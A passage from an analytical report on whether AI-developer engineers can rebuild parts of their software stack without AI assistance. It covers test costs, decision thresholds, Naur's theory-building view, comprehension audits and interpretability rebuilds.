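| Isolated network | 10 person-days and $15,000 of equipment | $45,000 |
| Referees | 30 person-days | $90,000 |
| Chips | 7,600 chip-hours | $21,000 |
| Work that agents would have added | 210 person-days at $2,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | | $1,086,000 |

The company would pay its engineers with or without a test, so the budget includes their pay as a rough measure of the work they would otherwise have done without AI. The line for agents covers the additional work they would have done with AI.

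The starting package takes a lot of work because people have to write the specification without AI, clean the logs, write the hidden tests and score the old system. A company could avoid much of this work by allowing AI-written documents. The referees need about 15 days to watch a quarter of the screen recordings at double speed, and another 15 to rule on the clock, score the results and read the code.

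The test uses eight chips for 30 days, plus chip time for twenty training runs for scoring. It allows only software from before 2025, so Nvidia's older H100 chips are a natural choice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 per chip-hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 per chip-hour for reserved blocks, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October). Even at Amazon's price, the chips would cost only about $45,000.

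Giving the team so few chips may therefore cost more than it saves. With 64 chips for 30 days, or about 46,000 chip-hours, the team could train eight models at once. The extra chips would cost $110,000 at the lower price. The team costs $20,000 a day in the budget, so the extra chips would save money if they spared it six days of waiting. If the company wants to test what the team could do in a real emergency, it should still limit the team to the chips that would be available then.

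### Why barring AI gets more expensive

Engineers who work without AI for 30 days also give up the work their agents would have done, and at OpenAI that work has grown very quickly. The median researcher there used $14 of AI a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz. OpenAI put the figure at more than $600 in mid-August, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that it was $2,400 by October. At those rates, the team would have given up about $1,700 of agent use over its 120 person-days in March and $288,000 in October.

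Most of this growth seems to come from researchers using agents more, not from paying more per token. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Spending on agents is a poor measure of what a company loses by barring them. The $2,400 is a list price, and OpenAI presumably pays much less to run its own models. Other staff can also use the chips while the team is away. The agents' running time is a poor measure too. Researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day in October, but several agents can run at once without achieving much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise noted that the August figure of 3.1 doesn't establish a 3.1-fold rise in productivity.

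A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a more useful estimate. The median respondent said they would, hypothetically, accept a team 40% smaller in return for three months' use of the most advanced agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. Agents therefore add $2,000 a day to the work of an engineer whose unassisted day is worth $3,000, and the budget uses that figure.

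That figure could easily be wrong because it comes from opinions, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them. It also ignores what the company saves by not running the agents, so the budget is probably somewhat too high. On the other hand, The Rundown AI describes a METR assessment in which Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If agents made engineers 1.9 times as productive, the agents would add $2,700 a day, and the test would cost about $1.2 million.

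Better agents make the test more expensive because they raise the value of the other work the team could have done. They don't shorten the test, since the team can't use them. If an engineer's day with agents were worth $10,000 instead of $5,000, the same test would cost about $2.1 million.

Some people would also lose much more work than average during a test. By August, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using more than $7,000 of AI a day, or $2.5 million a year by Tunguz's calculation. Managers will want to exclude them from the random selection. But they may be the most out of practice at working without AI, so excusing them would make the result look better than it should.

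A company that thinks it will eventually want a test has good reason to run one soon. A test now would displace less work than one in a year, and it would give the company a baseline for later tests.

### Three sizes of test

The same assumptions give cost estimates for a smaller exercise and a much larger one. For a two-day fault exercise, suppose four people take part and organisers spend ten person-days planting faults, disconnecting AI and refereeing. For the large rebuild, suppose eight people work for 30 days, then four of them look after a training run for another 60. The run takes six million chip-hours, about as many as Apertus needed, and organisers spend 240 person-days on the rebuild.

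| Test | Largest cost | One team | Three teams | 29 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day fault exercise | Organisers' time | $91,000 | $203,000 | $1.7 million |
| Example test | The team's time | $1.1 million | $2.7 million | $23 million |
| Rebuild with a large training run | Chips | $20 million | $59 million | $562 million |

Extra teams cost somewhat less than the first because they can share a specification and a set of planted faults. This saves little in the large rebuild, where every team needs its own training run. It takes 29 straight passes to be 95% confident that the pass rate is at least 90%, and that many attempts are therefore affordable only for short exercises.

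Chips make up 82% of the cost of the large rebuild, so its price depends on the rental market. At Amazon's price for reserved H100s, the chips alone would cost $36 million instead of $16 million. A company may also be unable to rent them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes almost no availability in early 2026, but by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Some prices still rose. The implied rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 went up 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

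A leading developer might consider $16 million for renting chips a small expense. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so the large run would cost about as much as eight hours of that spending. Tying up the chips could also delay the company's next model, which could be a bigger problem than the rent. Borrowing 16,384 chips for six hours would cost only about $270,000 and could expose some of the same faults in communication and recovery.

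### The case against keeping the skill

A critic of rebuild tests could say that AI agents are the next tool that engineers can rely on without being able to build, as compilers already are. Most programmers trust their compiler and spend their time on other things. They can't write one, and their employers don't test whether they could. On this view, asking engineers to write a serving engine by hand is like asking them to write machine code.

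Relying on AI agents to write a stack is riskier than relying on compilers. A programming language usually has a written definition, so engineers can check whether the compiler followed it. A request such as "make the scheduler faster" has no such definition, and an agent may satisfy it in many ways, some of them harmful. Compilers also change slowly, and a company can keep using an old version for years, while the agents that write its code may be quite different from one year to the next. Compilers do sometimes fail, as Anthropic found in 2025, and then somebody has to understand the layer below. The industry still has specialists who can do that for compilers, but it might not have them for AI stacks if every developer lets the skill lapse at the same time.

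The critic has a stronger argument about backups. A company that loses its own agents in an outage could switch to a second supplier or an older model in hours, while the median team in the eight-team example took 22 days to rebuild. Rehearsing the switch would cost about as much as a fault exercise, and for most outages it seems a better use of money than preparing people to write everything by hand.

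How much protection a second supplier gives depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of being unusable at some point in a given year, and they fail independently. Even if any two failures overlapped in time, the company would lose both in only 0.25% of years. But if one in five failures of the first AI had a cause that also disabled the second, that would rise to

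0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2%,

almost five times as often. Besides similar training, the two might share data centres or open-source libraries. Nobody knows what the true share is, and it is probably higher for an older model from the same company than for a rival's.

A second AI is also less useful when the company distrusts AI in general. If the second AI checked the first one's code and they agreed, the company would still have to decide whether to believe them. People who can judge the code without AI would then be very valuable, but the company may need only a few of them, so it doesn't follow that every engineer should be able to rebuild a serving engine.

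Keeping the skill is also expensive. If 20 engineers spent a tenth of their time working without AI, they would give up 460 person-days a year, worth $2.3 million on the budget's assumptions. If the company needed the skill once in a hundred years, it would spend $230 million per emergency. That could be worthwhile if the company would otherwise lose billions, but not if it could buy a rival's service instead.

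A company can run a rebuild test without committing to keeping the skill, so part of this objection doesn't apply to the test. The company might learn that its engineers can still do the work without special practice, in which case it can save the $2.3 million. It might also learn that they can't, and decide that a second supplier is enough.

The results could also serve as a human baseline if the company later gave the same package to its agents. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research and development have no human baseline, or have human scores only for eight or 40 hours of work. A team of four working eight-hour days would put in 960 hours over the example test.

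On balance, the case for being able to rebuild without AI help is weak for ordinary outages, because switching to another AI is faster and cheaper, but much stronger for a loss of trust in AI. A company that mainly fears outages should rehearse the switch first and pay for a rebuild test only if it thinks both AIs could plausibly fail together.

### When to run a test

A company should run a test when

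p × V > C,

where p is the chance that the result changes a decision for the better, V is the value of that change, and C is the cost of the test. If managers would do the same thing after a pass as after a failure, p is zero and the test has no value as a guide to that decision, however interesting the result.

Suppose a company is considering a $2 million programme that would keep a small group of engineers in practice for a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). Without a test, it would not fund the programme, because its managers think there is an 80% chance that the staff could already rebuild the engine in time. They put the chance of an emergency that requires a rebuild at 0.5% a year. If the staff weren't ready for one, the delay would cost the company $2 billion, which the programme would prevent.

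If the staff aren't ready, the programme saves an expected $10 million (0.5% of $2 billion) and costs $2 million, so V is $8 million. A test that always gave the right answer would change the decision 20% of the time, so it would be worth $1.6 million (20% of $8 million). That is more than the $1.1 million the test costs, so the company should run the test.

A single test can be wrong, though. Suppose it detects unready staff only 80% of the time, and ready staff fail 20% of the time through bad luck. Detecting unready staff is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $8 million, or $1.28 million. False alarms would waste 0.8 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $320,000, on an unneeded programme. The test is therefore worth $960,000, slightly less than it costs.

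A two-day fault exercise could be a better choice despite being less accurate. If it detected unready staff half the time and gave a false alarm 30% of the time, it would be worth $320,000 and cost $91,000. The company should start with this exercise.

The result depends mostly on the guess about how likely an emergency is. If the chance were 0.25% a year instead of 0.5%, V would fall to $3 million, and even a perfect test would be worth only $600,000. Nobody has good data on how often an AI developer will have to rebuild part of its stack without AI, so managers should try several values before they decide. If the 30-day test is worth its cost at some plausible values but not at others, they can run the cheap exercise and postpone the 30-day test until they know more.

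## Whether passing shows that people understand the system

Engineers who train an AI model can understand the software, the training recipe or the trained model, and understanding one does not guarantee understanding the others. Understanding the software includes knowing, for example, how the training loop saves a checkpoint. Understanding the recipe means knowing why the chosen data, model design and settings work. Understanding the trained model means knowing how its parameters produce a particular answer. Passing a rebuild test is decent evidence that people understand the software, weaker evidence that they understand the recipe, and almost no evidence that they understand the model.

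Suppose the four engineers in the example test write a flawless training loop of a few hundred lines, and each of them can explain every line. After twelve hours, the loop produces a model with a billion parameters. It set their values through many small corrections, without anyone choosing them, and the engineers can't tell from its code how the model recognises a question or why it gets a date wrong. They could repeat the whole process and understand the second model no better.

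A pass is only partial evidence that a team understands the training recipe, because the specification supplies the settings. A team can copy a learning rate without knowing why it works, and nobody will notice until something changes. If the loss then spiked, as it did when Apertus's developers reused OLMo 2's settings, the team wouldn't know which setting to adjust.

Understanding the software may be enough for a company preparing for an outage, but overseers who approve changes to training also need to understand the recipe. A rebuild test is not suited to finding out whether a model has learned to behave badly in rare situations.

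### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which Naur called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. People who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the program's real-world job, justify why each part is the way it is, and modify the program sensibly when needs change. An engineer with a theory of a serving engine could explain that its block table exists because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, and could justify the block size. If asked to let users cancel requests, the engineer would see that the eviction routine already frees memory and would reuse it.

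Naur's main example is a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, long design documents and the original programmers' advice. Even so, in several major proposals they ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. About ten years later, after other people had taken over the compiler without that advice, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

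Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He concluded that documents can't convey the theory, so newcomers can't revive the program from documents alone. He advised discarding the code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which is roughly what a rebuild team does. But the new team's theory will probably differ from the old one. If Naur is right, a team that passes has a theory of the engine it has just written, but may still be unable to change the company's own engine safely. Ginac points out that having an AI regenerate the code produces a new program without giving anyone a theory of it.

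Naur's claim is probably too strong. It rests on two cases and a philosophical argument. Raff reproduced about 140 machine learning papers without contacting their authors, so text is sometimes enough to rebuild what it describes, though Raff may not have understood the work as the authors did.

Naur took the idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. People can fish well or tell a good joke without being able to state any rules for it. Knowing the rules wouldn't be enough either, because people can apply a rule well or badly, and if applying it well required another rule, that rule would require another, without end. A theory in Naur's sense requires both kinds of knowledge, but a rebuild test mostly measures knowing how, and an oral examination mostly measures knowing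 that.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None of them got one working from published descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one. Collins later divided this kind of know-how into knowledge that people could write down but haven't, physical skill, and habits that people pick up only by belonging to a group. A better specification could supply only the first kind. A capable team might therefore fail a rebuild test because nobody had told it a trick that insiders take for granted.

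### Finishing without understanding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks in a programming library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. All the developers with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, so judging understanding by who finished would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

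Four developers left all the coding to the assistant. They were the fastest, at about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions to check their understanding, and they averaged 86%. An examiner would have learned little about this difference from their finished code. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

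A ban on AI prevents this kind of false pass only if people obey it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin found no such cheating on a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Even without AI, people can produce working code that they don't understand. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, say that guessing, copying and hidden misconceptions may play a part. In one of their exercises, beginners wrote a program that counted down to three rocket launches, with one loop inside another. When asked what their inner loop did, 17 of 68 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, and 15 of those 17 had passed all the automatic tests. A common mistake was to say that the inner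 loop printed "Lift off!"

Professional engineers are unlikely to be that confused about their own loops, but they could pass a rebuild test in the same ways without understanding the system. A member of the team may remember much of vLLM's public code and type it out. Engineers can change a memory setting until the crashes stop without learning why. If the criteria are narrow, a training loop may match the old one at the tested batch size and go wrong at any other. Thirty days is also long enough to learn a system from scratch. That's fine for a company preparing for an outage, but it makes a pass poor evidence that overseers understood the component when they approved it.

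A test can just as easily fail people who do understand the system. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, only 60% of the developers without AI finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of those with it. Several had struggled with basic Python that had nothing to do with the library, such as how to insert a number into a piece of text. Shen and Tamkin added hints on those points before the main study. An engineer who has directed agents for a year may know exactly how a cache manager should work and still lose days to forgotten syntax and build tools. The organisers could allow a week of practice on unrelated code beforehand, although a company testing its readiness for an outage shouldn't, because its engineers wouldn't get that practice before a real one.

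A careful team that understands the whole system can still fail the test because it works too slowly to meet the time limit. A team can also fail because it lacks hardware. If a fault appears only when several machines exchange data, a team with only one machine may know the likely cause but be unable to confirm it.

### How much a pass should change an estimate

The value of a pass depends on how often teams that don't understand the system would pass too. If p is the chance, before the test, that a team understands the system, then after a pass the chance is

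pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where a is the pass rate of teams that understand and b is the pass rate of teams that don't.

Suppose the organisers initially think there is a 50% chance that a team understands the system, and that teams that understand it pass 80% of the time, while teams that don't pass 30% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the team understands the system to 73%. If the organisers provide a generous starting package with detailed pseudocode, and the pass rate of teams that don't understand rises to 60%, a pass raises that chance only to 57%. That increase is hardly worth a month of four people's time if the company wants to measure understanding.

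Preventing false passes mainly makes a pass more informative, while preventing false failures mainly makes a failure more informative. If stricter rules cut b from 30% to 10%, a pass would raise the chance that people understand the system to 89%. If a practice week instead raised a from 80% to 95%, a pass would raise that chance to only 76%, but a failure would lower it to 7% instead of 22%.

These rates are invented, and real teams understand a system to varying degrees. There is some evidence that tests without AI can separate people whose ordinary work looks alike. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nothing effectively prevents people from using AI. Yao linked some of them to two elite competitions that ban outside help and hold supervised finals. Yao couldn't observe AI use, so the study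 relies on a pattern in practice records consistent with it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

After ChatGPT's release, users who hadn't reached either competition gained fewer rating points the more they showed this pattern. Each additional standard deviation was associated with about 18 fewer points, or about 6% of their average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached one. In the university competition, finalists who had started after AI coding tools arrived tended to have higher team scores if they had shifted more towards the pattern, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

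Yao's interpretation is that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to practise better, and that mostly the second group gets through the qualifying rounds. The data can't settle this, since a programmer who is simply improving would also solve more problems at the first attempt. People who expect a test without AI may practise differently, in which case some of the skill the test detects comes from preparing for it. Contest problems are new each time, whereas the design of a serving engine is published, so b is probably higher in a rebuild test than in a programming contest.

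### Comprehension audits

Asking people what they understand may take less work than a rebuild test. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work could be a finished experiment, a change to the training recipe or a faster version of a system. Whoever directed it and accepted the result has to answer for all of it, however much AI wrote.

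The auditors ideally come from outside the company and work inside it for months. They read the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team, then call a meeting on too little notice for anyone to cram. Staff answer on the spot and may use AI only to bring up files. If an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, they must say so. The auditors repeat each answer back in their own words, then ask follow-up questions.

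The depth of knowledge they expect depends on the topic.

| Required level | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

At the limited level, staff don't have to know more about deep learning than the industry generally knows. This is a sensible concession, because otherwise almost every trained model would fail its audit. But a company could then pass every audit with a model that nobody can explain, just as it could pass a rebuild test with one.

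The team passes if, for each important question, at least one person in the room can answer adequately. If a gap is in a less important area, or was left by a colleague who recently departed, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline for fixing it. The team fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows the auditors that it has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no penalty in their performance reviews.

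Staff can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team can't improve its result by studying. If the meeting doesn't take place in the allowed time, the work goes on hold until it does.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team fails although it explains its system's design well. The system runs many experiments, ranks them by a combined score and automatically passes on the best model. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader replies that the system would exclude it. A colleague then checks the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore beat runs that finished, and nobody knows whether this has ever happened.

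In the other case, an engineer has dismissed a strange benchmark result based on a second run, and admits under questioning that the reasoning doesn't hold up. That team passes with recommendations because the engineer knew what had happened and what remained unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues want the audit to grade understanding separately from the quality of the science.

The idea has had no real trial. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or around 144 working days in total. A single run of the example test takes 210 working days, including preparation. One aim of the pilot is to find out whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had missed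 problems.

### What explaining and rebuilding each catch

Evidence from teaching suggests that explanations measure something that finished code doesn't. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI examiner question 247 students about programs they had written, with AI help allowed, for an operating systems course. Students typed answers to three questions per examination about specific lines of their code. The programs scored so close to the maximum on automatic tests that the scores hardly distinguished students. Marks for the explanations had almost no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but correlated moderately with students' overall grades (0.42). Overall grades are a rough measure of understanding, and Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the AI's marks with those of human examiners.

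People can also explain a system well without understanding it. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an oral examination in which the teacher first removes all comments from the student's program. AI-written code usually comes with fluent comments, and a student could appear to understand the code by reading them aloud. Engineers could do the same with an AI-written design document.

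The two methods catch different gaps.

| Gap in the team's knowledge | Oral examination | Rebuild test |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong belief about how the current system behaves | Likely to catch it, if an auditor asks | Unlikely, because the team builds its own version |
| No idea why a setting has its value | Likely | Unlikely, if the specification supplies the value |
| Can describe the design but can't make it work | Unlikely | Likely |
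| A necessary detail that nobody thinks to ask about | Unlikely | Likely, if the system fails without it |
| No explanation of the trained model's behaviour | No | No |

The experiment-ranking system illustrates the first row of the table. If its specification excluded unfinished runs, a rebuild team would write code to exclude them and pass, and nobody would learn that the system in daily use handled them differently. A cache manager illustrates the opposite weakness. An engineer might explain perfectly how the engine shares blocks of memory between requests, then write a version that frees a block while another request is still using it. An auditor might never ask about that case, but under heavy load the engine would soon produce garbage.

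### Rebuilding part of a trained model

People can make a copy that works perfectly and still understand very little about the original. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from brain research to a simulation of the 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. Hobbyists had reconstructed the chip's circuits from photographs, and the simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were necessary for only one game. A transistor does the same simple job whatever game is running, so it would be a mistake to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Even with complete data and a faithful copy, their methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

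A better test of whether people understand part of a neural network is to have them build that part from their explanation of how it works, without training it. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) with neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. They worked out how earlier neurons, which respond to short lines, combine to detect a curve at a particular angle, then wrote a program that set the connection strengths accordingly. The resulting neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones did. Because the program generated the connection strengths from the explanation instead of copying them from the trained network, this is good evidence that the explanation is roughly right, at least for that small family of neurons.

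Newer work covers more of a model but tests its explanations less strictly. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced some layers of a small language model with parts designed to be easier to interpret. The altered model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers trained the replacement parts to imitate the originals, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that a person could have written them.

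An AI developer could use the method of *Curve Circuits* for a small test of its interpretability staff. The staff could explain one behaviour of the one-billion-parameter model, such as closing a bracket, then write a replacement for the parts involved and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Passing would be evidence that they understand that behaviour, but not that they understand the rest of the model.

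### Predicting, modifying and diagnosing

The organisers can make a pass more informative by giving the team a few short tasks after the rebuild. They should give each task to a randomly chosen member working alone, because one strong engineer can get a team of four through a rebuild.

To test prediction, the organisers could describe ten changes, ask whether each would raise or lower some measurement, such as speed, memory use or loss, and then make the changes to check the answers. Someone who understands the system well enough to get each question right 80% of the time would have a 68% chance of at least eight correct answers, compared with about 5% for someone who guesses. But an engineer with only general knowledge might get 65% of such questions right, and would then have a 26% chance of reaching eight. The best questions are therefore ones that general knowledge would lead an engineer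 to answer wrongly, for instance because this engine has an unusual feature. Questions about the training settings would also test whether the engineer understands the recipe or merely copied it.

A modification task comes closest to Naur's own test. *Mitigating “Epistemic Debt” in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports on beginners who built software with AI and then had to maintain it without AI. Of those who had used AI without restriction, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those whose AI tool came with prompts meant to keep them thinking about the code. The two groups had been equally productive. If engineers with and without understanding passed a modification task at those rates (61% and 23%), a pass would raise the chance that they understand the system from the 57% left by the generous starting package to 78%. That is a big assumption,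 since the study's participants were novices and the groups differed in their tools, not directly in their understanding. The calculation also treats the rebuild and the modification as independent, which they wouldn't be if happening to remember vLLM's code helped with both.

The organisers should look at how the engineer makes the change as well as whether it works. In Naur's compiler example, the second group's proposals might have worked, but only people with the theory could see that those proposals would spoil the design. If the new task is to give some users priority, an engineer who understands the scheduler might change the order of its queue, while one who doesn't might build a second scheduler beside it.

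To test diagnosis, the organisers can plant a fault, as in a game day. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their groups on the quiz's debugging questions, possibly because the developers without AI had run into and fixed more of their own errors. Ideally, the organisers would plant similar faults in the rebuilt engine and the company's original, and let the engineer read the original's code for the first time. If the engineer finds the fault quickly in the rebuilt engine but struggles to find it in the original, the company has people who can write a serving engine but don't understand the one it runs.
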